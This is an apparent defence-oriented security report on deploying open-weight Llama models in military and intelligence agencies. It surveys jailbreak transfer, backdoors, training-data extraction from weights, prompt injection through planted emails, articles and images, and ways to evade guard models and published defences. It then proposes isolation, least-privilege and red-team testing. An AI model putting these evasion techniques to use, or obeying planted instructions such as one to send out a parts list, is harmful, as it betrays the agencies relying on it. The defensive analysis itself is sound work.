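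The researchers credit LoRA itself, writing that LoRA adaptation "fundamentally reshapes" the attacker's search. But the adapter in this test was TrapSuffix, so the zero is not evidence of how an adapter trained for ordinary work would perform. Tan and colleagues' attack succeeded most of the time against ordinary LoRA versions of Llama. A contractor with a logistics LoRA cannot cite the TrapSuffix result to show that its system is safe.

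Even for TrapSuffix, the zero may overstate the protection. Du and colleagues took the harmful requests for both training and testing from JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100. Their training raises L for suffixes with traps and keeps it even higher for other suffixes, so the model learns to withhold harmful answers to those requests whatever suffix follows. Some of the protection could come from ordinary safety training on the test questions, and a test with new requests would show how much.

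The headline figure also needs correcting. Du and colleagues report an average success rate "below 0.01%" for attacks aimed directly at the defended models, but their results table gives 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1 percent. They also exclude successful jailbreaks that contained a trap, on the grounds that the operator could trace them. The attacks produced 124 jailbreaks, 109 of them traceable, in what appear to be 1,500 attempts. Counting all 124 gives a success rate of about 8 percent, compared with 53 percent without the defence. That is still a large improvement, but a traceable jailbreak is harmless only if someone checks the prompt for traps before anyone uses the answer.

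Du and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the defence. They gave the attacker between 20 and 100 percent of the traps to avoid, and none of the attacks worked. Extending the search to 4,000 steps did not help either. But they tested only one attack method, GCG, on one model, with 25 requests at each level of disclosure. Zero successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11 percent. GCG was also one of the weaker attacks on that model, with a 28 percent success rate before the defence, compared with 94 percent for the strongest.

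An agency would most need to know how well the defence works against an attacker who understands the method but not the specific traps, and who trains stand-in models with its own traps. Tan and colleagues tested something similar on PGP-Guard, their secret-key defence, by letting the attacker guess keys. Du and colleagues' tests with known traps don't cover this case, because their attacker searched for weaknesses in one defended model rather than weaknesses shared by several models with different traps.

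The defence's adapter takes about 16 megabytes of memory and adds no noticeable delay, and the researchers trained it on four graphics processors. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell by less than a point for Llama 3 8B, 1.5 points for Qwen2.5 7B and about 4 points for Vicuna 13B. The defence covers only attacks that search for a suffix, so it does not address a slanted news article that a foreign service has written for a summariser to read.

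Two of the seven researchers, including the first author, work at the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA university that publishes the journal in which the ChatBIT article appeared. An American agency that adopted TrapSuffix should therefore assume that Chinese military researchers understand it thoroughly. By Kerckhoffs's principle, that would be acceptable if the defense worked with only the traps kept secret, but the experiments do not yet establish that it does.

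### Different copies for different users

If a thousand laptops carry the same secret adapter, an adversary that captures one laptop has the adapter for all of them. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for image classifiers. In its scenario, a seller supplies the same model to many buyers, one of whom is malicious. That buyer might experiment on the model in their own car until they find an altered road sign that the car misreads, then put the sign where another buyer's car will pass.

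The seller could train each copy separately from a different random start. In a test on traffic signs, 6.5 percent of the attacks found on one copy also worked on another. The researchers' own method, which adds a small component to the finished model, reduced this to 0.5 percent. The component creates artificial weak spots in different places in each copy, and an attacker's search tends to find the nearest one, which other copies don't have.

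The method needs no retraining, so a seller can produce many copies cheaply. Earlier researchers had trained groups of models together to make them differ, but the computation required grew with the square of the number of models, and their largest experiments used two and six models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also found that the protection weakened gradually as more buyers pooled their copies.

The study assumes that an attacker can query its own copy but cannot read the weights, and that nobody outside the seller has the original model. Neither assumption holds for Llama. An adversary can search the public Llama, which has no artificial weak spots, for real ones that every copy inherits. The 6.5 percent figure for separate training does not apply either, because all copies of Llama start from the same weights, and Chang and colleagues' evidence suggests they share most of their weaknesses.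 Training a language model from scratch for each brigade would be far too expensive.

A cheaper option is to give each unit a TrapSuffix adapter with its own traps. The adapters are small enough to distribute easily. If the traps in a hostile prompt matched one unit's list, they might also reveal which copy the attacker had practised on, though Du and colleagues list that kind of tracing as future work. An agency would first have to test whether attacks built on one unit's copy fail on another's. Even if they do, using different copies would only limit the damage from a capture, because attacks on whatever the copies have in common would still work.

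### What an adversary finds on a captured laptop

EdgeRunner AI designs its models for places where capture is a real possibility. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that in a war the enemy may destroy a data center or cut the link to it, and that security rules keep classified work off public networks, so they run the model on the user's own machine. In their tests, gpt-oss-20b produced 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air and 95 on a MacBook Pro, compared with 155 for GPT-5 over the internet. On their military test sets, the fine-tuned version matched or beat GPT-5 in 10 of 12 comparisons.

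The same design puts everything the adversary lacks on one machine. Besides running the model, the software searches the user's documents, cites passages from them in its answers, and offers logging and export. An adversary that captured the laptop and got past its encryption could get the fine-tuned weights, the standing instructions, the documents and a record of what the user had asked.

An adversary who obtains the weights also gains white-box access to the model on every other machine that runs the same copy. In Tan and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, such access nearly tripled the success rate of the GCG attack. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest using special hardware that can hide weights even from someone who holds the device. EdgeRunner AI also supports commodity laptops and mobile phones, so a buyer would have to check what protection each machine offers.

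A captured model also contains traces of its training data, and these are easier to read when the base model is open-weight. The adversary already has the original, so it can subtract the original's weights or activations from the captured model's and study the difference. If the operator stores its changes in a separate LoRA file, the adversary can skip the subtraction, because the file contains only the changes.

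### Reading the subject of the training

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) worked out what models had been trained on without seeing the training data. They ran a fine-tuned model and its original on the same 10,000 ordinary web texts, recorded the internal signals for the first few words of each, and averaged the difference. They then found the words closest to this average. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the web texts had nothing to do with finance. When they greatly amplified the difference and added it to the model's signals as it wrote, the model began producing text that resembled its training data.

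To measure how much this revealed, they gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to describe the purpose of the training. The agent identified the general subject for 91 percent of the 33 models tested, which had between 1 and 32 billion weights and included several Llamas. An agent that lacked the comparison but could ask each model 50 questions identified the subject for 39 percent. On specific details, the first agent earned high grades for 30 percent of the models and the second for 1 percent. The method worked about equally well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with an earlier stage of the original, so the adversary would not need to know exactly where the training had started.

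These were extreme cases because each model had learned from texts on a single subject. The researchers think the model adapts by keeping that subject slightly active whatever text it is processing. Training on a wider field left fainter traces, and the broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left few or none. Comparing EdgeRunner 20B with gpt-oss-20b might therefore reveal little beyond the use of military training material, which the company has announced. A narrow adapter is much riskier. If a unit trained one on the ports, roads and dialect of a single region, the enemy could learn from the subject alone where the unit expected to fight.

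Mixing unrelated text into the training data is a simple countermeasure. Adding one part web text to ten parts specialist text weakened the traces considerably. With equal parts, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, which it could earn by naming the general subject. Mixing had drawbacks, most clearly in a small Llama model, which learned the intended material less well. Minder and colleagues also warn that they cannot rule out other problems. Mixing hides the subject from this method, but what the model learned from the specialist text is still in the weights.

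### Working back to the training data

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to find public texts that could stand in for the secret ones. Training on any text moves the weights a little in some direction. If θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned weights and g(x) for the movement that text x would cause, the method looks for a set of texts with a high value of

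Σ g(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

The product is large when the two movements are in similar directions. Suppose a model had only two weights and training had changed them by 3 and 1. A text that moves them by 2 and 1 scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, while one that moves them by −1 and 2 scores 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. The first text is a much better candidate for text resembling the real training data.

The researchers chose 1,000 texts this way, trained a new model on them, and compared it with models trained on random texts or on the real data. Better models have higher accuracy and lower perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step.

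| Task and model | Random texts | Texts chosen from the weights | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, GPT-2 medium (accuracy) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia topics, GPT-2 medium (accuracy) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, GPT-2 medium (accuracy) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Web text, Llama 3.2 1B (perplexity) | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |
| Web text, Llama 3.2 3B (perplexity) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

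An adversary could thus recover part of the benefit of private training data without having the data. That would help it copy the model or train better stand-ins, but it falls far short of revealing the secrets in the data. For the Llama models, the texts the method chose were hardly more similar to the real training texts than random texts were, on either of the researchers' measures. The method can choose only from texts the adversary already has. Its results improved when the researchers put more of the real training data into that collection, and they conclude that an adversary may be able to locate such data there. A foreign intelligence service with leaked documents might use the method to find out which of them an agency had trained on.

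*WARP* (2026) estimates the proportions of different kinds of text in a model's training data. Its average error was about 5 percentage points on BERT and 10 on GPT-2 Small, both small, old models. If that accuracy held for a military model, an adversary might learn that an agency had trained it far more heavily on air defence than on logistics.

None of these methods reproduces the training documents. But Morris and colleagues note that models easily memorise small fine-tuning datasets, and other researchers have gotten language models to repeat individual training examples. EdgeRunner AI trained its final version on the same 1.6 million records ten times, and repetition generally makes memorisation more likely. An agency that trained a model the same way on secret reports should expect it to reproduce some sentences from them, though the studies above don't show how often this would happen.

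A closed base model would make these comparisons harder, because an adversary that stole the trained version would not have the base weights to subtract from it. However, *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) describes an attack that reconstructs a hidden original model from several LoRA versions of it. Each version is the original plus a small correction, so having several narrows down what the original can be. If an agency gave every unit a different LoRA version of one secret model, an adversary that stole several of them would have what it needs for such an attack.

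### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defense official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Companies' models were already answering questions about classified material. According to the article, as quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, training on such material would present "unique security risks" because surveillance reports or battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models.

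The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that training would take place in accredited data centers, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials first wanted to measure how well the models performed with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The department's May agreements allow AI companies' systems to run on its classified networks, but this does not by itself permit training on the data there.

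These safeguards mainly protect the data during training. Afterwards, the model may still reveal secrets to its authorized users. According to a daily.dev summary of the article, experts considered leaks to the public internet manageable and worried more about information passing between military departments with different clearances. An analyst might ask an innocent question and receive the name of an undercover operative. Ordinary file permissions cannot prevent this, because the name is stored in the weights of a model the analyst is allowed to use.

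Keeping secret reports in a searchable document store is safer than training a model on them. The software can check each user's clearance before it passes a report to the model, and an administrator can delete a report that should not be there, which nobody can reliably do with trained weights. Agencies should therefore use training to teach a model vocabulary, format and doctrine, and keep names, places and plans in the document store.

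### When the adapter, prompts and logs should be classified

Under the 2009 US executive order on classified information, anyone who restates classified information or generates it in a new form must carry over the source's markings. The order also allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something the separate items do not. The order was not written with model weights in mind, and The Decoder's account of the Pentagon plan does not cover how the department would mark them. Given the research on leakage, the cautious reading is that both rules apply to weights. The table lists what would follow from that reading.

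| Item | Suggested handling |
|---|---|
| Public weights, stored separately | Unclassified, but check that nobody has altered them |
| Adapter or weights trained on classified data | The highest level of anything in the training data |
| Merged, compressed or partly trained copies | The same level as the finished adapter |
| Adapter trained only on unclassified data | Classified if the subject or the combination of sources reveals a plan or a weakness |
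| List of traps or secret key | At least the level of the most sensitive system it protects |
| Standing instructions | The level of the most sensitive fact in them |
| Logs and exports | The highest level among the question, the retrieved documents and the answer |

Officials should not lower an adapter's classification just because testers failed to extract a secret from it. The testers may have used weaker methods than an adversary will have in five years, and an adversary who captures the file can keep it until then. An official who wants an unclassified adapter should train a new one on unclassified sources.

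Everyone who can query a model needs clearance for everything in its training data, unless the operator has a separate LoRA adapter for each group.

Standing instructions and logs are easy to overlook because they look like ordinary software files. An instruction such as "give priority to reports about the northern crossing" can disclose a plan by itself. Operators should write the instructions for a field laptop assuming the enemy will read them. Logs can be worse, since a week of questions can show what a unit is worried about even if every answer came from a public manual. A field device should keep logs only as long as the unit needs them, and software that exports them should attach the marking automatically.

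If a laptop goes missing, its operator should treat the adapter and any traps as known to the enemy, withdraw them from every other machine that uses them, and train a replacement with new traps. The replacement will not protect secrets in the lost adapter, so the operator also needs to tell the owners of the training data which documents were used. To do that, it must have kept a list of them somewhere other than on the laptop.

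## Checking the copy, isolating the system and limiting what it can do

An adversary can get a secret fine-tuned model by capturing one laptop that holds it, so an agency also needs protections that work when the adversary knows the model. The companies that brought Llama into government have described their protections in a sentence or two each, and most of the protections they describe keep data from leaking out.

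### What the deployers say they rely on

Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* offers the company's military models "exclusively in controlled U.S. government environments". This is the most relevant of the deployers' statements when an adversary holds the public Llama 3, because such an environment stops outsiders from querying or copying the fine-tuned version. It does not protect the model from a planted document that arrives by the normal route. The company also says it tests the models for performance, reliability and safety. The benchmarks it describes check whether a model knows military subjects and government terminology, and a model could pass them and still be vulnerable to attacks developed on the public Llama.

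Lockheed Martin (2024) built Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large quantities of data "securely and on premises", and said that more than 40,000 of its American employees were already using it. Running the tool on premises addresses only leakage, by keeping the company's questions and documents off another firm's computers. An outsider cannot query the tool, but any of these employees could paste in text that someone else had prepared on a public copy of Llama.

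The hosting Clegg described, on Amazon's and Microsoft's secure clouds or through IBM in agencies' own data centers, likewise concerns the safety of an agency's data. Meta later claimed that organisations using Llama keep "complete control over both the model and their data" and described this as enhanced security. That is fair about the data, but an agency controls only its own copy of the model.

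Scale AI's Dan Tadross came closest to discussing the wider risk when he told DefenseScoop, days after the ChatBIT story broke, that not adopting the technology was riskier than adopting it in a measured way. He may be right, but this judgement about the balance of risks doesn't describe any protection. All these statements are short and promotional, and the companies have presumably given their customers fuller security documents. A buyer should check those documents for a test by someone who had practised on the public weights.

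The table lists the measures an agency can take itself, with the signs that one of them has failed.

| Measure | Failure it stops | Sign that it has failed | If the attacker knows the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying the copy | Someone swaps or alters the weights after publication | Fixed test questions start getting different answers | Still works |
| Safe file formats and patched software | A model file or a software flaw lets an attacker run code | The server starts unfamiliar programs | Still works |
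| Network isolation | Outsiders query the model or take data out | Traffic to an address not on the approved list | Still works, but planted material gets in |
| Screening inputs | Crude or familiar injected instructions | Reviewers find planted text that raised no alarm | Much weaker, above all if the guard model is public too |
| Separating untrusted text from authority | A planted instruction triggers an action | An action that no user requested | Still works |
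| Limiting permissions | A misled model reads, sends or deletes too much | The model reaches a file or tool its task does not need | Still works |
| Human review | A false summary becomes a decision | Reviewers miss errors that testers inserted | Works if reviewers check independent sources |
| Logs and a replacement model | An attack goes unnoticed or leaves no fallback | Missing entries, or a failed practice switch | Still works, with fewer warnings |

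### Verifying the weights

An attacker could replace the weights on a download site or alter them later on the agency's own server. To detect this, the agency computes a hash, a short number derived from the whole file, and compares it with the one the developer published. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size, and changing a single weight gives a completely different hash. Someone who controls the download page could change both the file and the published hash, so a digital signature gives better protection. The developer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

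The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, recommends both methods. The agencies advise deployers to keep hashes in a secure vault, away from the archived models, and to inspect an imported model in a separate secure zone before tuning or running it. They also recommend continuing the scans after installation, because a check at download cannot detect later changes.

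A matching hash confirms that the agency's copy of an open-weight model is exactly the file that Meta published, and therefore exactly the file that an adversary has.

A hash also can't reveal a fault that was already in the file. Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) guidance, which the NSA co-signed, says that hashes and signatures verify a file only against its source and miss any change made before publication. One such fault is a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until a specific trigger appears. Suppose someone puts thousands of web pages online that teach a model to describe a certain shipping company as trustworthy whenever a report contains a certain five-word phrase. A developer collects the pages, trains the model on them and publishes the weights with their hash. The hash an agency computes from its copy will match the published one, because the backdoor was in the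 weights before the developer hashed them.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a hidden trigger. If the trigger could be any five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about three million years to try them all. With open-weight models, unlike hosted ones, analysts can also search the model's internals for suspicious signals, but no such search can prove that a model has no hidden trigger.

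### CISA on open weights and missing training data

Official guidance addresses open-weight models most directly on the risk of undetected manipulation. In July 2026 CISA published a guide to open-source software for federal agencies. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), CISA warns that developers can release AI models under an open-source licence without the training data, and that an agency may then be unable to tell whether anyone has manipulated the model. CISA recommends treating such a model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and managing its risks more strictly. This applies to Llama, because Meta does not disclose its training data.

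CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security* quotes CISA's general view that agencies can inspect open-source code themselves instead of trusting the vendor, which is a common argument for open software. Open-weight models lack much of this benefit because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code. Æva Black, who used to lead CISA's work on open-source software, singled out the recommendation about deploying unverifiable open-weight models on sensitive networks.

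CISA is concerned here with what someone may have put into the weights. An agency also has to consider what an adversary can learn from them, which calls for different remedies. Disclosing all of Llama's training data would help with the first problem but might slightly worsen the second, because an adversary could build better stand-ins.

Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance includes some partial remedies for poisoned weights. An agency can run the same task through several models and investigate when one gives a very different answer. It can also prune, compress or fine-tune a model, which may disrupt malware or some kinds of poisoning but often reduces performance. But if jailbreaks that work on public Llama models usually survive fine-tuning, a backdoor might too, and the agency wouldn't know which trigger to test.

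### Loading and serving the model safely

Some older model file formats can carry program code that runs when someone loads the file, so a malicious file can do harm before anyone uses the model. Formats such as safetensors hold only the numbers and their labels, so loading them does not run code from the file. The Australian guidance notes that secure formats rarely have significant drawbacks, and that malicious model files continue to get past the security checks of popular sharing platforms. Earlier, CISA's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence* urged sites that distribute models, weights or training data to adopt the security principles the agency had developed for software repositories.

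The serving software, which loads the weights and passes requests to the model, needs the same attention as any other server program. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, researchers have found critical flaws in several major AI frameworks, including some that would let an attacker take over the machine. An attacker can use such a flaw without knowing anything about the model. In 2024, attackers tampered with a published AI library, and people who installed it unknowingly installed a cryptocurrency miner too.

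An agency that downloads the weights also becomes responsible for patching. A vendor has to supply the updates for its own product, as *Open source code just as secure as proprietary software* explains in its account of the CISA guide, but an agency that uses open-source software has to track flaws in it and in every component it relies on. Isolation makes this harder because an administrator on a classified network may have to carry each update across the boundary and test it before installing it, so a known flaw can stay open longer than on an ordinary office computer.

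The US Department of Defense sets out a formal process for these steps in its *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). The infrastructure that hosts a model needs its own authorization. The model goes through a shorter assessment, which includes integrity checks, code review, supply chain review and a list of software components, and the results go into the host's authorization file. If the team cannot fix a serious finding before deployment, the authorizing official can refuse approval or accept the risk in writing, with a plan to deal with it. An agency that runs a downloaded Llama model on its own server must complete both the infrastructure authorization and the model assessment.

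The guide does not apply retroactively, but the department asks owners of existing systems to use it in their annual reviews and, where feasible, when they update those systems. Defense Llama was in use before the July 2025 version appeared, so a buyer should ask when someone last assessed it against that version. The renamed Department of War (2025) has since announced a new five-phase process for managing cybersecurity risk, so a contractor should confirm with the authorizing official which rules apply.

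The NSA and its partners call weights "a particularly critical component to protect" and recommend vaults, encryption and two-person control. That advice suits a fine-tuned version or a private adapter, but an unmodified Llama model needs protection only against tampering.

### What still gets into an isolated network

The NSA guidance recommends isolating a system in ways that don't depend on keeping the model secret: running models inside hardened containers or virtual machines, configuring firewalls to allow only approved connections, and having a quick way to cut all inbound connections during a major incident.

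But an intelligence system has to take in outside material to analyse, such as web reports, captured documents, photographs and emails from suppliers. Some networks use a data diode, a device that physically lets data flow in only one direction. A diode that points inward stops stolen files from leaving, but it still lets in any text an adversary has planted in the incoming material.

An agency can remove hidden text from documents by converting every page to an image and extracting the words with character recognition software. Text that was invisible on the page does not appear in the image. This does not help against visible text, such as an ordinary-looking article worded to mislead a summariser.

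Images need separate treatment because a model that accepts them can also read instructions in them, such as text on a poster in a photograph or in a screenshot. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defenses for AI agents that browse the web, using pages whose visible instructions conceal a malicious purpose. Some attackers use a fixed page, while others get up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended agent and improve the page each time. In another test, attackers reuse pages they developed on a different agent, without querying the target.

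That last arrangement resembles the position of a foreign intelligence service outside an isolated network. An agency buying protection for an imagery system should therefore ask how well the protection worked against transferred attacks. It should also ask how well it worked against attackers who had feedback, since an insider might supply some. Where a task does not need images, a text-only model prevents attacks through images, provided that no other program converts pictures to text for it.

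### Guard models and adaptive attacks

A guard model screens what goes into another model or what comes out of it. Meta publishes a series called Llama Guard for this purpose, so an agency that deploys Llama might well choose it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models on 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. The three Llama Guard versions, one of them a community release, let through 97 to 99 percent of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5 to 21.8 percent of the harmful ones. The least accurate of the ten models classified 38.0 percent of the prompts correctly, compared with 35.3 percent for a filter that let everything through.

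The test may have been unfair to Llama Guard. More than half of the harmful prompts came from a collection of real-world jailbreaks. These are often templates with a blank for the forbidden request. Meta trained Llama Guard to recognise harmful content, so it could reasonably pass a template that doesn't contain any. An agency that wants to catch injected instructions needs a filter trained to detect them, and has to test it on documents like the ones it handles.

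The results for new prompts are more worrying. Young wrote 145 prompts for the study, all but ten of them harmful. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the most accurate model overall, scored 91.0 percent on the published prompts and 33.8 percent on the new ones, but one IBM model's score fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some developers had trained their models on the published prompts. The new prompts were also subtler, framing requests as research or business, which may explain part of the drop. A foreign service would write its own text, so the score on new prompts is the better guide to how well a filter would work against it.

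Two of the guard models sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. The software around a guard model should therefore accept only the labels it expects and block the input when it gets anything else. In military use, a guard model made for the general public would presumably block many of the questions about munitions and tactics that Scale AI trained Defense Llama to answer. An operator who loosens it to allow those questions may also make it worse at catching hostile text.

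Anyone can study a published guard model offline, as they can Llama itself. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of planted articles. An adversary who writes one article blind has a 10 percent chance of getting it through. An adversary with a copy of the filter can write 50 drafts, run them all and publish one that passes. If the drafts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 percent. The filter's catch rate on articles that weren't tested against it first is then a very poor guide to how well it will stop this adversary.

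A private guard model only partly avoids this problem. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025), most of the evasion techniques tested worked better against a closed commercial filter when the attackers had first studied an open one. But these attackers could submit attempts to the closed filter, which isolation would prevent.

Published results tend to overstate how well defenses work, because researchers often test them on a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although the original papers for most of the 12 reported attack success rates near zero. An adversary outside a classified network could not adapt its attacks this way to the agency's exact setup, but it could adapt them to any published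 defense that it can run with Llama on its own computers.

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a more general result: a proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, that no finite set of guardrails can resist every hostile prompt. He built it on Kurt Gödel's 1931 work, which showed that a finite set of rules cannot settle every question in mathematics. The proof doesn't provide a method for finding a successful prompt or an estimate of how long the search would take, so a filter could still be good enough in practice.

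Vassilev's practical goal is to make finding an attack take more resources than the attacker has. He recommends constant testing by red teams, frequent updates to the guardrails, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly. Open weights make this goal harder to achieve because they reduce the resources needed to search for an attack.

A filter is still worth having because it is cheap and most of the injected text that researchers have found on the web so far is crude. A blocked document is also useful to an intelligence agency because it suggests that somebody is trying to reach the system. But operators should plan the rest of the system assuming that some planted text will get through.

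### Separating untrusted text from the power to act

Once planted text reaches the model, the damage depends on what the model can do. A military logistics office might use Llama to read emails from suppliers and update a delivery schedule. In a careless design, the same model reads the emails, searches the parts database, edits the schedule and sends replies. An email with a hidden instruction could then make it send the parts list to an outside address.

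In a safer design, the model that reads the emails has no tools. It fills in a form with a part number, a quantity and a date. Ordinary software then checks that the part exists, the quantity is plausible and the date is in the future. A separate program updates the schedule only after these checks and a command from a member of staff. If an email contains an instruction to send the parts list somewhere, the model may try to follow it, but it can't access the list or send anything.

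This protection does not weaken when the adversary has the weights. Even an attack that makes Llama follow the planted instruction every time cannot give it a tool that the operator left out. The adversary can still get a false date into the form, so separation protects the system's actions much better than the information in the form.

Designers can easily undo the separation by accident. If the first model passes a free-text summary to a second model that has tools, the summary may contain the planted instruction. Limiting the first model's output to fixed fields, numbers and choices from a list leaves far less room for that instruction. When a task needs free text, the model that receives it should have no more authority than the one that read the original.

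The NSA guidance includes least privilege, the rule that every user and program gets only the access its task requires. For a system built on Llama, this would usually mean:

- searching documents with the permissions of the person asking, so that the model cannot fetch a report that this person may not read
- read-only access unless the task requires changes
- no email, web or file-transfer tools on a system that only writes summaries
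- a limit on how many records one request can retrieve
- a person's approval, outside the model, before anything irreversible.

Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. The model may not follow a standing instruction not to send email, and an adversary can practise getting around such instructions on its own copy. External enforcement matters most for the integrations that Scale AI has offered for Defense Llama, which include command and control platforms. A model that can only read from such a platform can mislead its users, but if it also has permission to write, it could change what other units see or do.

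### Human review

Isolating a model cannot stop it from producing a false summary, so someone has to check the summary before it affects a decision. Tadross told DefenseScoop that he expects the technology to reduce the number of people at a headquarters who pull data together, so that fewer people can use more data and decide faster. But the people who pull data together also notice when a report contradicts something they read that morning, so a headquarters that replaces them with a model loses one of its best checks on that model.

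An agency can rarely review everything. If an analyst receives 200 summaries a day and needs five minutes to compare each with its sources, the checking takes 1,000 minutes, or more than two eight-hour days. The agency can instead require a check of every summary that supports an action, such as boarding a ship or moving a unit, and of a random sample of the rest.

When an adversary knows the model, the value of review depends on what the reviewer checks. Rereading the summary achieves little, because the adversary may have tested the article until Llama's summaries of it sounded convincing. Asking a second copy of Llama is not much better, since it may make the same mistake. The reviewer needs evidence that the adversary did not write, such as satellite images or a report from a different kind of source. Opening the original article will expose a hidden instruction or a bad summary, but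 not a lie in the article itself.

People who approve summaries all day may also stop reading them. An agency can measure this by inserting a few false summaries and removing them before anyone acts on them. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, they detected 70 percent in that test, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent. A falling rate is a better warning than complaints from the reviewers, who may not know what they are missing.

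### Logs and a replacement model

The NSA guidance advises deployers to log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and to watch for frequent or repetitive inputs, which can indicate an automated attack. This warning sign depends on attackers experimenting on the target system. Attackers who hold the weights can experiment on their own copy instead, so the agency's log may show only the finished attack, contained in a single document that looks ordinary.

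The log is therefore more useful for tracing an attack afterwards than for detecting one. If each entry records which documents the model read, which version was running and who received the answer, investigators who discover one planted article can find every summary that used it and warn the readers. Without those details, they would have to treat all recent summaries as suspect.

An agency also needs a way to take a compromised model out of service. The NSA and its partners recommend automated rollback to the last known good version, and a full evaluation before any new version goes into use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a registry of the exact versions the organisation has tested and approved. Rollback works well when a bad update or a tampered file caused the problem.

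Going back to an earlier version works badly when the weakness comes from the public model, because every earlier version built on the same Llama model probably has it too. The agency needs a replacement from another model family, already assessed and approved for the same network. Some attacks will work on both models, but an adversary that has prepared for Llama would have to redo much of its work.

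Switching is quicker if the rest of the system does not depend on Llama. Documents, permissions, logs and output checks can stay outside the model, where a replacement can use them unchanged. Standing instructions and fine-tuning usually need to be reworked for the replacement, and the operator should do this before an emergency. A practice switch once or twice a year would show how long the change takes and which tasks the replacement does worse. If it takes three weeks, commanders need another way of working in the meantime and should know in advance which tasks they would hand back to people.

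## Testing the system and deciding whether to use it

An agency can verify its copy of Llama, isolate the network and limit the model's permissions, and still not know how often a planted document would get past these safeguards and do harm. Published attack rates can't tell it, because they were measured on other systems. The agency has to test its own system, using testers who have only what the adversary has.

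### Putting the testers in the adversary's position

An agency can copy the setup that Tan and colleagues used, in which the attacker has the public model but no contact with the target and no knowledge of its private training. For a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B that summarises foreign news for analysts, an acceptance test on this pattern could run as follows:

1. Before anyone sees a result, the agency writes down which outcomes count as harm and how many it would tolerate.
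2. A team outside the agency's network receives the public Llama 3 8B, the vendor's announcements and whatever military doctrine is online. It may train stand-ins, within a fixed budget of time and computing.
3. The team hands over a finished set of documents and gets no feedback until the test is over.
4. A second team feeds the documents into the deployed system by the normal route, mixed with ordinary reports, so that the analysts cannot tell which are which.
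5. The second team withdraws every planted report before anyone acts on it.

An agency should count every document that does harm on its own system, including any that failed on the public model. This is the one way its scoring should differ from that of Tan and colleagues, who counted a jailbreak as transferred only if it worked on both the public model and the fine-tuned one.

Test results depend heavily on the testers' skill. In the experiments on Llama 3 8B, one attack method succeeded about six times as often as another that started from the same public model. An agency that tested with only the weaker method would have badly underestimated its exposure. The test report should therefore name the methods used, and the agency should repeat the test when better ones appear.

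Two more teams, with different access, would make the result much more informative.

| What the testers hold | Adversary they stand for | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| The public model the system was built on | A foreign service outside the network | The main figure for acceptance |
| An unrelated public model | A service that has only general knowledge of language models | Shows how much the right weights add |
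| The deployed weights, instructions and filters | A service that has captured a laptop | Shows what the agency loses if secrecy fails |

Suppose the first team does harm in 9 of 60 simulated campaigns and the second in 8 of 60. Having the right weights then helps the first team very little, and switching to a model whose weights only the vendor has would probably not help the agency much. If the second team does harm in only 1 of 60, the agency has a good reason to look at other models.

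A chatbot needs a different test from a summariser that reads one document at a time. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models for Cisco with single-message and multi-message attacks, and found weaknesses in all eight. Staff who paste hostile text into a chat may ask follow-up questions about it, so chatbot tests should include whole conversations.

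### Counting harm as well as bad answers

A model's bad answer does not always cause harm. In the logistics office described earlier, ordinary software would reject any nonsense that a planted email caused the model to enter in the form. Harm can also follow from an accurate answer. If a foreign outlet publishes a false report about a naval exercise, Llama may summarise it accurately and the analyst may still be misled.

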